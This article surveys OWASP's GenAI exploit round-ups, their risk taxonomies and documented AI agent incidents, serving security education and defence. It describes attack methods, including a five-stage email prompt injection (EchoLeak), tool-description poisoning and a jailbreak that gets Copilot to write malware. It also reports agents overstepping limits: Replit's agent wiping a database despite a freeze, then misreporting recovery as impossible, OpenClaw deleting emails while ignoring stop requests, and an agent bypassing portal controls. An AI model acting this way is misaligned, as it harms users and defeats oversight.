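# The OWASP GenAI Security Project's exploit round-ups and the AI agent incidents they record

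## What the round-ups are and which risk lists they use

The OWASP GenAI exploit round-ups are periodic lists of attacks on generative AI systems, failures of those systems and newly disclosed weaknesses in them. The GenAI Security Project, an open-source community within the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), publishes them. OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked list of the ten most serious web application risks. Five round-ups have appeared, the first in March 2025 and the latest in autumn 2026. Each describes a few cases and labels them with codes from OWASP's own lists of AI risks, so readers can look up the general risk behind a case and OWASP's advice on it.

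The project grew out of one of those lists, a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT). On 27 March 2025, three weeks after the first round-up, OWASP renamed it the GenAI Security Project because its work had spread well beyond the list. By September 2026, OWASP (2026) put the project's membership at more than 30,000. Its Agentic Security Initiative, which OWASP launched in the winter of 2024–25, works on AI agents, systems that take actions. The initiative later produced a second Top 10, for agents. The two lists share some leadership. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes himself as a founding co-lead of the LLM list and co-lead of the agentic initiative.

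### Basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, besides generating text, chooses and carries out actions through tools, with some independence from its user. The surrounding program gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a request, such as a mailbox search. The program runs the search and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. This loop matters for security because text that the agent picks up at one step can change what it does at the next, and because the agent usually acts with permissions that belong to its user or employer.

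Coding assistants, such as GitHub Copilot, are AI tools that write or change code. Some only suggest lines, but many can open a developer's files, run commands and use stored credentials, which effectively makes them agents.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to their tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to AI applications through this protocol. The server supplies a plain-language description of each tool, which the model relies on to decide when and how to use it. Anyone who controls the description can therefore influence the model.

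Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the developer's rules, the user's request and any documents the program has fetched all reach the model as text, and models cannot reliably tell commands from material they should only read. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in, and indirect when it is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An indirect injection can work even if the victim does nothing unusual. OWASP also classes jailbreaks, in which a user words a request so that the model drops its own safety rules, as prompt injection.

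A CVE is a public identifier for one software vulnerability. For example, CVE-2025-23254 identifies a flaw in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models. CVEs work well for defects that a vendor can fix with a new version, but less well for agent failures. If an agent deletes the wrong emails using permissions its user gave it, there may be no single defect for a CVE to identify.

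### Publication history

| Issue | Published | Period covered | Entries | Entries on agents, coding assistants or MCP servers | Risk lists used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | 6 March 2025 | January–February 2025 | 6 | 1 | LLM Top 10, mostly with 2023–24 codes |
| Q2 2025 | 14 July 2025 | March–June 2025 | 14 | 2 | LLM Top 10, no edition named |
| Q1 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 1 January–11 April 2026 | 8 | 5, or 7 on a broad count | LLM Top 10 2025; Agentic Top 10 |
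| Q2 2026 | July or August 2026 | 1 April–30 June 2026 | 6 | Up to 6 | Probably LLM Top 10 2025 and Agentic Top 10 |
| Q3 2026 | October 2026, by the 27th | 1 July–30 September 2026 | No figure in OWASP's summary | No figure in OWASP's summary | LLM Top 10 2026; Agentic Top 10 |

The publication dates of the last two issues are inferred from the order of OWASP's listings. The Q2 2026 issue came out before the August 2026 LLM Top 10, so it probably used the 2025 edition. The Q3 issue came out after the end of the period it covers and before OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026), dated 27 October.

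Claw Times (2026), a news site, named all eight entries for Q1 2026. Five plainly belong in the column: an inbox deletion by an OpenClaw agent, a data leak through an internal agent at Meta, privilege abuse in Google's Vertex AI, a leak of the source code for Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and attacks on an MCP feature of the agent-building tool Flowise. Whether two more belong depends on the definition. In one, attackers used Claude as a tool against Mexican government agencies. The other is an indirect prompt injection against an AI feature of Grafana, a system-monitoring program. The eighth is a compromise of LiteLLM, a software component that connects applications to models.

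OWASP describes the subject of its Q2 2026 round-up as "AI integrations, coding tools, and browser agents", so all six entries may count as AI agent incidents, depending on how much independence the integrations had.

Agents went from one of six entries, and two of fourteen, to more than half of the entries in the Q1 2026 issue. These figures don't show how often incidents occur, because the editors choose what to include and OWASP changed the title along the way, from a round-up of "Gen AI" incidents to one of "GenAI and Agentic AI" exploits. The first issue also covers two months and the second four, while the Q1 and Q2 2026 issues overlap by eleven days.

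### How OWASP gathers and presents entries

In the first issue, OWASP (2025) called the round-up "a semi-regular blog" and said it was not exhaustive. The material comes from online sources and direct reports. Anyone can submit a case through a public Google form, and people with an account on OWASP's Slack can post it in a dedicated channel. OWASP (2025) repeated all of this word for word in the second issue. OWASP (2026) also described the Q1 2026 issue as "not designed to be an exhaustive report", and the summaries of the two later issues describe the cases or incidents as "selected". Neither 2025 introduction gives a rule for selecting cases. If a case is missing from the round-ups, the editors may not have known about it or may have thought it minor.

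OWASP's round-ups cover exploits "involving or targeting" generative AI, so they include crimes in which AI was only a tool. Two of the six entries in the first issue are frauds that used cloned voices, and the second issue includes Sony Music's removal of 75,000 imitation recordings from streaming services. These cases have little in common with an attack on an agent beyond the use of generative AI.

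Entries in the 2025 issues follow a fixed template:

- a description of one to three sentences;
- an incident summary with name, date and place, affected organisations, type of attack and system affected;
- an impact assessment;
- an attack breakdown, which explains how the attack worked;
- the matching codes from the LLM Top 10;
- potential mitigations;
- a call to action, usually with separate advice for security teams, developers and users.

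The template has no field for whether an attacker ever used the weakness. OWASP says it mixes documented exploits with research, but readers have to work out which is which, usually from the impact assessment. In the first issue's entry on GitHub Copilot, for example, the words "no public breach occurred" appear in the middle of the assessment, after two sentences on what the flaws allowed. The headings are the same for both kinds of entry, so a laboratory demonstration and an $18.5 million theft each have an "Attack Type" and a list of "Affected Organizations".

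The round-ups also show signs of quick editing. The first issue has six entries, but its contents list omits the one about malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. One entry in the second issue describes a data exposure that began on 29 January 2025, a month before the start of the period the issue covers.

### The gap in late 2025 and the agentic incident tracker

OWASP's blog listings have no round-up for July to December 2025. The Q1 2026 issue appeared nine months after the Q2 2025 issue, with other announcements in between. OWASP writes in its opening that it has published a list of the last quarter's major incidents "for the last two years", but the series was then thirteen months old and had two earlier issues.

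A shortage of incidents does not explain the gap. The attack on Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, took place in July 2025, during the months that no round-up covers. OWASP (2025) used it to illustrate one category when it presented its Agentic Top 10 in December 2025.

The Agentic Security Initiative partly fills the gap with its own table on GitHub, "ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents". Each row gives the incident, a short summary of its impact, a mapping to the initiative's risk categories and links to further analysis. Round-up entries offer far more, including an attack breakdown and advice. But contributors can revise the table at any time, and they were doing so during the gap. On 30 September 2025, the GitHub user almogbhl (2025) replaced thirteen lines of it in *Update ASI_Agentic_Exploits_Incidents.md*. The mapping column at first referred to an older taxonomy from the initiative,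 Threats and Mitigations, but later versions use codes from the Agentic Top 10.

The tracker is a partial substitute at best. It accepts only incidents involving agents, so it excludes the voice-cloning frauds and similar cases that make up much of the 2025 round-ups. Its coverage of agents also depends on who volunteers to add rows. In May 2026 another GitHub user, ppcvote (2026), in *ASI Tracker*, proposed adding three incidents involving agents that handle cryptocurrency, and argued that every existing row was about developer tools or general-purpose agents.

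### The LLM Top 10 in three editions

The codes LLM01 to LLM10 are ranks in a particular edition of the list, and OWASP reassigns them when it revises the list. It announced the 2025 edition on 19 November 2024. The 2026 edition followed in August 2026, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists its ten categories in order.

| Code | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
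| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Insecure Output Handling | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
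| LLM06 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| LLM08 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

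Only LLM01 has kept its meaning throughout. Without a year, "LLM07" could refer to a badly designed plugin, a leaked system prompt or a false statement by a model. The first round-up's labels can easily be misread because they mostly follow the 2023–24 edition, although the 2025 edition had been out for more than three months.

Excessive agency means that an application gives a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. It is the category most closely related to agents, and it has risen from eighth place to sixth and then third. Supply chain risks come from third-party components, such as a model or library downloaded from a public site. Poisoning is tampering with the data a model learns from. Improper output handling occurs when a program passes a model's output to a browser, database or command line without checking it first, so the text runs as a command. Unbounded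 consumption covers requests that exhaust a service or run up its owner's bill. It broadened the older category of denial of service.

In 2025, leakage of the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, was a category of its own. In 2026, hidden context exposure replaced it. Vector and embedding weaknesses concern retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The program finds the documents by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. An attacker may be able to plant entries in the store of embeddings or extract private data from it.

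### The Agentic Top 10

OWASP released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025 but labels it the 2026 edition. The list took more than a year to develop, and OWASP (2025) says more than 100 people contributed. The prefix ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative.

| Code | Name | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent to a different goal, often with instructions hidden in content it reads |
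| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a tool that it has permission to use, but in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials or inherited permissions let the agent act far beyond its task |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, MCP server or other outside component is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Text that reaches the agent ends up running as code |
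| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants content in the agent's stored memory or reference material, which then affects later work |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept messages from one another without checking the sender or the content |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault in one agent or step spreads through the systems connected to it |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve a risky action or disclose data because they trust the agent's output |
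| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | The agent acts outside its design or guardrails, with or without an attacker |

The security company CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?* applies the LLM list to systems that generate content and the agentic list to systems that take autonomous action, and recommends that security teams use them together. The lists overlap a good deal. Goal hijack is often prompt injection against an agent, and both lists have a supply chain category.

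The agentic categories also overlap with each other, since some name a way in (ASI01, ASI04) and others a result (ASI05, ASI08). If an attacker hides instructions in a document and gets an agent to run a harmful command, the incident could fall under ASI01, ASI02 and ASI05 at once. Multiple labels are therefore normal in the round-ups. For example, the Q1 2026 entry on the Mexican government breach is labelled LLM06, LLM02 and ASI02. LLM06 there means excessive agency, as in the 2025 edition, but in the numbering that OWASP adopted four months later it means unbounded consumption.

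## Weaknesses that researchers demonstrated

The 2025 round-ups have three entries on agents, coding assistants or MCP. None documents an attack, although OWASP describes one of the weaknesses as if attackers had exploited it. The Q1 2026 issue adds two weaknesses with no known victim. In every case, part of the system relied on something an attacker could control, such as a setting or an email.

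| Weakness | Found by | Made public | Fixed | OWASP's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, agreement jailbreak | Apex Security | 31 January 2025 | Unclear | LLM01 |
| GitHub Copilot, token interception | Apex Security | 31 January 2025 | Unclear | LLM07, LLM06 |
| Poisoned tool descriptions, GPT-4.1 | OWASP names no one | April 2025 | OWASP mentions no fix | LLM01, LLM02, LLM05, LLM07, LLM08, LLM09 |
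| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Aim Security | June 2025 | June 2025 | LLM02, LLM09 |
| GrafanaGhost | Not stated | By April 2026 | Not stated | From both Top 10s, codes not stated |
| Vertex AI "Double Agent" | Unnamed researchers | By April 2026 | Not stated | From both Top 10s, codes not stated |

The codes are as OWASP printed them. In the Q2 2025 issue, several names beside the codes don't match any edition of the list. For example, LLM02 appears as "Indirect Prompt Injection".

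### GitHub Copilot

Apex Security published two findings about GitHub Copilot, and OWASP combined them in one entry. In both, Copilot's own user defeats the safeguards.

Copilot normally refuses to write malware, but Apex found that it would often comply if the request opened with a word of agreement. OWASP suggests that the model interpreted the agreeable tone as approval from the system. A simpler explanation is that language models continue a text the way similar texts usually continue, and help usually follows agreement. Either way, GitHub was relying on the model's training to make it refuse, and the wording of a request could get around that training. The jailbreak could give harmful code to someone who asked for it, but it exposed nobody's data.

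In the second finding, Apex captured the token that Copilot's extension for the code editor VS Code sent with its requests. A token is a string of characters that proves a program's right to use an online service. VS Code lets users route their traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server of their choice, so Apex pointed the extension at its own server and read the token there. With the token, the researchers could use OpenAI's models directly, including the o1 reasoning model, without GitHub's licence checks or content filters.

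The extension trusted whoever controlled the editor's settings, but a user who wants free access to expensive models has a reason to abuse those settings. GitHub would bear most of the loss, in revenue and in control over how people use the models. OWASP also advises against using Copilot on untrusted networks, where somebody else might intercept the token. One remedy it proposes is certificate pinning, which makes a program accept only a server identity it already knows, so an intercepting server cannot impersonate the real one.

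The entry is unclear about whether GitHub fixed either flaw. OWASP tells development teams to install "the latest Copilot version with these fixes", but a few lines earlier it recommends patched versions "once available", and it gives no version number.

### Poisoned tool descriptions and GPT-4.1

Tool poisoning is an attack on the user in which someone offers a useful tool and hides instructions for the model in its description. An application that connects to the tool passes the whole description to the model, while the user may see only a name and a short summary. The model can then follow the hidden instructions as if they came from the developer. For example, it might fetch private data through another tool and send it along with a routine request. The application's designers had assumed that a description is only documentation.

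OWASP's entry covers OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but the weakness is not unique to that model. OWASP lists "any platform using Model Context Protocol (MCP)-based tools" among the affected organisations. Training may make a model more resistant, but the application controls which tool descriptions reach the model and what the tools may do.

OWASP writes that attackers exploited the weakness in April 2025 and that data was exfiltrated without users' consent. It names no attacker, victim or compromised application, and its list of affected organisations covers everyone who might be vulnerable. The impact assessment is more cautious than the rest of the entry, describing the impact as "potential exfiltration". By contrast, the same issue's entry on a real exposure, DeepSeek's open database, gives dates, a count of more than a million records and the name of the security firm that reported it.

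The word "attackers" in these round-ups is weak evidence that a real attack took place. In the first issue, OWASP writes that attackers planted malicious models on Hugging Face and that loading such a model compromised the developer's system. But in its impact assessment, OWASP calls the models a proof of concept and reports no large-scale damage.

The incident that OWASP calls "GPT‑4.1 Echo Chamber / Tool Poisoning Jailbreak" appears to be a research demonstration. Tool poisoning became widely known through research by the security company Invariant Labs, which described it at the beginning of April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 about two weeks later, so that first disclosure cannot have been about this model. The incident's name suggests a second source, because Echo Chamber is a different technique, which the company NeuralTrust published in June 2025. It steers a chatbot towards forbidden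 output over several turns of conversation and needs no tools. The entry's date range, April to June, would fit a merger of the two.

OWASP recommends validating tool descriptions, limiting what tools may do and monitoring the model's behaviour while they run. An MCP server can change its descriptions after installation, so validating them only at installation is not enough. Permission limits are more reliable because they still apply after the model has been fooled.

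### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a separate product from GitHub Copilot, answers questions using the emails, files and chats that an employee can open at work. Aim Security, an AI security company, found that an outsider could use Microsoft 365 Copilot to extract a company's internal data by sending an email. The flaw became known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). OWASP's entry includes neither the name nor the identifier, so searching the round-up for either will not find it.

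The attack had five stages:

1. The attacker sends an email to an employee of the target company. It contains instructions for the model, but they read as if they were meant for a person, so Microsoft's filter for injected commands does not catch them.
2. The email waits in the mailbox. The employee does not have to open it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot a work question. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the attacker's email together with internal documents.
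4. The model receives all of this as one input. It follows the instructions in the email, picks out sensitive information from the other material and puts it into a web address in its answer.
5. The address is that of an image, which the employee's software tries to load automatically. That request carries the information out. It passes through a Microsoft service that the software already trusts, so the restrictions on outside websites do not stop it.

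OWASP calls this a "scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company led the model to use data that the text's sender had no right to see. Copilot was allowed to read both the email and the documents because the employee was. The mistake was to assume that both could safely go into the same input when data could leave the company through the output.

"Zero-click" means that the victim did not have to click on anything the attacker sent. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. Copilot can search most of what an employee can read, so the possible exposure was large. However, a single attempt could take only what Copilot had retrieved into that conversation.

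OWASP recommends filtering the input, but this is weak protection on its own, since Microsoft had a filter and Aim got past it with ordinary wording. OWASP also recommends warning users, which does little when they have nothing suspicious to notice. A third recommendation, "context confinement", would address the cause if the term means keeping outsiders' text away from confidential material. But an assistant that cannot consider a customer's email alongside the company's own files is much less useful.

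Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, and customers had nothing to install. OWASP, however, dates the fix to Microsoft's monthly security release in June 2025 and advises customers to confirm they have applied their updates. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers.

### GrafanaGhost

The same pattern appears in the Q1 2026 issue. Grafana is a system-monitoring program with AI features that help staff interpret data. Claw Times describes GrafanaGhost as a path for extracting data through indirect prompt injection against Grafana's AI integration. It mentions no attacker or victim and says the path "was found", which suggests that this was research.

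This weakness is a particular problem in a monitoring program because the program collects records of what happens on other systems, and those records often include text from strangers, such as the web addresses that visitors request. An outsider may therefore be able to get text to the model without sending anyone a message. The program may also hold figures about a company's infrastructure or business that an attacker would want. As EchoLeak showed, a company can't assume that material inside its own system is safe for a model to read.

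### Vertex AI's default permissions

The other demonstration from that issue showed how far a compromised agent could reach on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for building and running AI models and agents. In SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, OWASP's project team writes that researchers uncovered a "Double Agent" scenario on the platform. An agent with too many privileges could use its default permissions to read sensitive data, extract credentials and move on to other cloud resources.

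An agent on a cloud platform runs under its own identity, much like an employee's account, and the platform's default permissions determine what that identity can access unless the customer changes them. Broad defaults are dangerous because an attacker may obtain the agent's credentials. An attacker who only controls the agent is limited to what its tools can do, but one who has its credentials can use them in other programs to do anything the identity permits.

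Here, it was wrong to assume that a platform's default permissions suit the agent's task. A customer may have built an agent to answer questions about one set of documents and never learned that its identity also gave it access to others. Unlike EchoLeak, the scenario does not depend on a particular method of entry. The excess permissions would matter equally whether an attacker hijacked an agent through prompt injection or persuaded someone to deploy a malicious one.

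Claw Times writes that Vertex AI "was exploited", while the OWASP project team describes researchers discovering what an agent "could" do. The team's account deserves more weight because OWASP produced the round-up. Neither account includes a response from Google. The team also writes that many of the quarter's risks came from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than traditional software bugs. A vendor can patch a bug for everyone at once, but a safer default often doesn't change existing projects, so each customer has to review what its agents can access.

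### The later 2026 issues

According to OWASP's summary, the six cases in the Q2 2026 issue show how AI systems can turn "ordinary inputs or delegated access" into security exposure. EchoLeak is an example involving ordinary inputs, and Double Agent is one involving delegated access. The six cases include incidents and technical disclosures, but the summary does not name them or give the number of each. The Q3 summary also mentions incidents and "exploit disclosures" without identifying any.

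OWASP's advice for Q2 would have helped against most of the earlier demonstrations. OWASP advises defenders to constrain tools and credentials, monitor what agents do and "preserve input provenance", which means keeping track of where each piece of text came from. A program that tracks this can refuse to let text from a stranger's email trigger an action.

Claw Times expected the Q2 issue to include several flaws disclosed in mid-April 2026, too late for the Q1 issue. It was writing in April, before OWASP had chosen its six cases. Its list includes MCPwn, a flaw in the MCP feature of nginx-ui, a control panel for web servers, and flaws in LangChain-ChatChat and Agent Zero that allowed outsiders to run code. It also includes ShareLeak in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and PipeLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce, two products that companies use to build agents.

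### What a demonstration can and cannot show

A successful demonstration proves that an attack works on the version and configuration the researchers tested. That is enough to justify a repair, and it can show that a vendor was wrong about its own defences. Aim Security showed that Microsoft's filter and its restrictions on outside websites could both fail in the same attack. Testing each defence separately might not have revealed this.

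A demonstration does not show how often attackers use such a path. OWASP ranked prompt injection first again in its August 2026 list, although SC Media's *Prompt injection remains top LLM threat, OWASP report finds* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. One possible reason is that attackers have easier options than a five-stage injection. In June 2025, according to OWASP, researchers got into the system behind McDonald's hiring chatbot by guessing the password "123456", and could see personal details of up to 64 million applicants.

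Victims may also fail to notice an attack. After one like EchoLeak, the employee sees an ordinary-looking answer and has no reason to report anything, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence of safety. Microsoft's statement that no customers were affected is stronger evidence, because the company runs the service and can examine its records. But Microsoft has an interest in finding no harm, and outsiders cannot easily repeat the check.

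Demonstrations are even less useful for estimating harm. The harm from Apex's token interception would depend on how many people copied it and how much computing they used, which GitHub might be able to estimate but the researchers could not. Severity scores do not measure actual harm either. MCPwn scored 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws, but that score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, regardless of how many victims there were.

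## Attacks and failures that caused harm

Six of the eight entries in the Q1 2026 round-up involve a real attack or damage. In three, criminals attacked AI software or a supplier, or exploited a leak from one. In another, attackers used AI tools against government agencies. In the remaining two, an agent contributed to harm without an attacker. These incidents need different remedies, because a company that installs every patch and vets every supplier can still lose its email if it gives an agent too much freedom.

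Claw Times gives OWASP's labels for only one of the six, the Mexican breach. Daily AI Bites' *CATASTROPHE* (2026) gives labels for two more, but it is an alarmist article that gets the facts of several incidents wrong. Its labels for the Mexican breach match those in Claw Times, but the others remain unconfirmed. The table also includes three incidents from the second half of 2025, which fell between round-ups.

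| Incident | Date | Confirmed damage | OWASP's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowise | Exploitation reported April 2026 | Attackers used the flaw; no named victim | Codes not stated |
| LiteLLM and Mercor | March 2026 | Malicious releases; breach at Mercor | Codes not stated |
| Claude Code leak and lures | From 31 March 2026 | Source code exposed; malware distributed | LLM02, supply chain (unconfirmed) |
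| Mexican government agencies | From December 2025 | About 150 GB of data, according to investigators; agencies dispute parts | LLM06, LLM02, ASI02 |
| OpenClaw inbox | February 2026 | One user's emails deleted | ASI08 (unconfirmed) |
| Meta internal agent | March 2026 | Data open to unauthorised staff for two hours | Codes not stated |
| Amazon Q | July 2025 | Tampered release; no known data loss | No round-up; in the Agentic Top 10 |
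| Replit | July 2025 | Production database deleted, later restored | No round-up; in the Agentic Top 10 |
| postmark-mcp | September 2025 | Package copied users' emails to its author | No round-up; in the Agentic Top 10 |

### Attacks on AI software and its suppliers

Flowise users build agents from ready-made components. One of these, CustomMCP, lets users enter settings for connecting to an MCP server. Flowise ran part of those settings as code without checking it, so anyone able to submit settings could take over the machine. The flaw (CVE-2025-59528) scored 10 out of 10 on CVSS. Flowise's developers had fixed it by September 2025.

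VulnCheck, a company that monitors attacks on known vulnerabilities, reported in early April 2026 that someone was exploiting the flaw from a single internet address, more than six months after the fix. It named no victims. VulnCheck also counted more than 12,000 Flowise installations that anyone on the internet could reach, though this is not a count of victims, and some owners had presumably updated. An attack on a vulnerable server could do a lot of damage because Flowise servers often hold the keys to the models and databases their agents use.

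LiteLLM users could be harmed by installing an update. LiteLLM often holds an application's access keys for models from many companies. Its developers used Trivy, a security scanner, when they built new versions. A criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy and used it to obtain the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. On 24 March 2026 the group published two malicious versions, which searched each computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them out.

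The malicious versions were available for only a few hours. An engineer discovered them because a mistake in the malware made his computer run out of memory. LiteLLM was on his computer only because an MCP plugin in his code editor depended on it. F5's *CASI leaderboard shifts, developer role attack, and three concerning incidents* calls the compromised LiteLLM a "credential harvester" that operated across five package ecosystems, the public libraries from which developers download software.

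Mercor recruits specialists who produce training data for AI companies. On 31 March it confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it and said it was one of thousands of affected companies. The extortion group Lapsus$, which had a reason to exaggerate, claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data. SC Media reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor and that there were fears the breach had exposed contractors' information and the AI labs' methods for producing training data. The breach and the pause are well established, but it is unclear how much the labs lost.

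The Claude Code entry covers an accidental leak and the crimes that followed. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its coding assistant with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the program's source code. Last Week in AI Security (2026), a weekly digest, gives the length of the code as 500,000 lines. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said the release exposed no customer data or credentials. F5 blames a bug in the bundler, the program that combines source files for release. Both may be right, since someone could have failed to notice that the bundler had included the file by mistake.

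Copies spread within hours, so Anthropic could not undo the exposure. Criminals then set up pages on GitHub where they claimed to offer the leaked code. The security company Zscaler found that one of the downloads installed Vidar, which steals passwords, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Zscaler did not establish how many people had run it.

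The leaked code was Claude Code's own, and the lures harmed people who went looking for it, not people who simply used the assistant. Nobody had to break into Claude Code, and the lures would have worked with any sought-after file. Claw Times nevertheless writes that the assistant "was used in a supply chain attack", and Daily AI Bites says attackers used it to extract code from other people's repositories.

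### The breach of Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, discovered this campaign and recovered records of the attacker's conversations with Claude. Bloomberg published the company's findings in February 2026. The attack began in December 2025. The attacker wrote to Claude in Spanish and presented the work as a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays outsiders to find its weaknesses. Claude refused some requests at first, but after the attacker gave it detailed instructions to follow, it began helping to find weaknesses, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data. The attacker also consulted ChatGPT.

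Gambit said the attacker stole about 150 GB of data, including voter records, government employees' credentials and material related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has roughly 130 million inhabitants, so 195 million cannot be the number of people affected. Anthropic investigated, stopped the activity and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's description of how the attacker used Claude. OpenAI also banned accounts, but said its models had refused requests that broke its rules.

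Mexican authorities confirmed much less. The electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access, the state government of Jalisco denied being breached, and the tax authority found no sign of a breach in its records. Agencies may miss an intrusion or be reluctant to admit one, and a young security company gains publicity from a large discovery. The evidence that Claude assisted an attack is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact amount stolen from each agency.

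Accounts also conflict on who the attacker was. Last Week in AI Security attributes the breach to hackers linked to China who used Claude and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Claw Times refers to "AI-assisted nation-state attacks". Gambit had not identified the attacker and told Bloomberg it did not believe a foreign government was involved. Gambit's view deserves more weight because it had access to the conversations.

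In a later technical report, Gambit attributed about three quarters of the commands run on the agencies' systems to Claude Code, so it did much more than give advice. But the systems also had many weaknesses that a skilled human attacker could have used without AI. SC Media writes that AI reduced the time and effort such an intrusion takes. This is plausible, but nobody can observe how the same attacker would have done without it.

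### Agents that failed without an attacker

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. The inbox deletion in the round-up matches an incident that Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X in February 2026. She had asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

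Her real inbox was much larger. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw replaces the earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, her instruction to wait was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting emails and kept going while she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer to end it.

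The damage was to one person's mailbox. Daily AI Bites describes this as an attack on "enterprise email infrastructure" with possible loss of legal evidence, but Yue's account supports neither claim. The explanation about compaction is Yue's own, but it fits how such agents work. Giving an agent permission only to read email would prevent it from deleting any, even if it lost an instruction given in the conversation.

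The Information reported in March 2026 that a Meta employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer gave the question to an AI agent to analyse, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. The advice was wrong, and when the employee followed it, a large amount of company and user data was exposed for two hours to engineers who were not authorised to see it. Meta classed the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

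Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data, that the agent had only answered a question, and that further checks by the employee would have prevented the exposure. This fairly describes the last step, but the agent had still published something its user had not approved. Last Week in AI Security notes that Meta announced no public plan to prevent a repeat. The digest's headline, that the agent exposed data "autonomously", leaves out the employee's role. Claw Times ignores the bad advice in attributing the leak to "a privilege or configuration failure".

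OWASP's summaries of its Q2 and Q3 2026 issues add no confirmed case to these. A likely candidate for the Q3 issue is an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026), the agent bypassed the portal's controls and accessed non-public files, but investigators found no patient records among them. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to June and reports that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. OWASP selects Q3 cases by when they were reported, so this one would qualify because it became public in September.

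### Three incidents from late 2025

OWASP's agentic incident tracker records the three best-known agent incidents from the months without a round-up, and the Agentic Top 10 uses them all as examples. On 5 December 2025 the project's team also wrote in SC Media that recent breaches involving MCP showed how servers with broad privileges make data theft possible.

**Amazon Q.** In July 2025 an outsider exploited a badly configured access token to add text to the public source code of Amazon Q's extension for VS Code. The text instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released version 1.84.0 with this text on 17 July and replaced it a few days later. Developers had installed the extension nearly a million times across all versions, but far fewer will have received the tampered one.

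Amazon said that a syntax error had stopped the planted text from working and that no customer had lost anything. The person responsible told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security, though nobody can check that motive. Still, a stranger's instructions passed through Amazon's review and reached customers. OWASP used the case to illustrate tool misuse (ASI02) when it launched the Agentic Top 10, and the list itself also cites it under supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04).

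**Replit.** Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying it out and had told the agent to make no more changes. The agent still ran a command that wiped his production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and recovered it. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", a word that many news reports repeated. When a model is asked to explain a mistake, it gives a plausible explanation that may not be the real cause. The agent had access to live data while working on unfinished software, and this was the cause Replit could fix. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that Replit would separate development databases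 from production ones. OWASP's launch material uses the case as an example of rogue agents (ASI10), while the list has it under unexpected code execution (ASI05).

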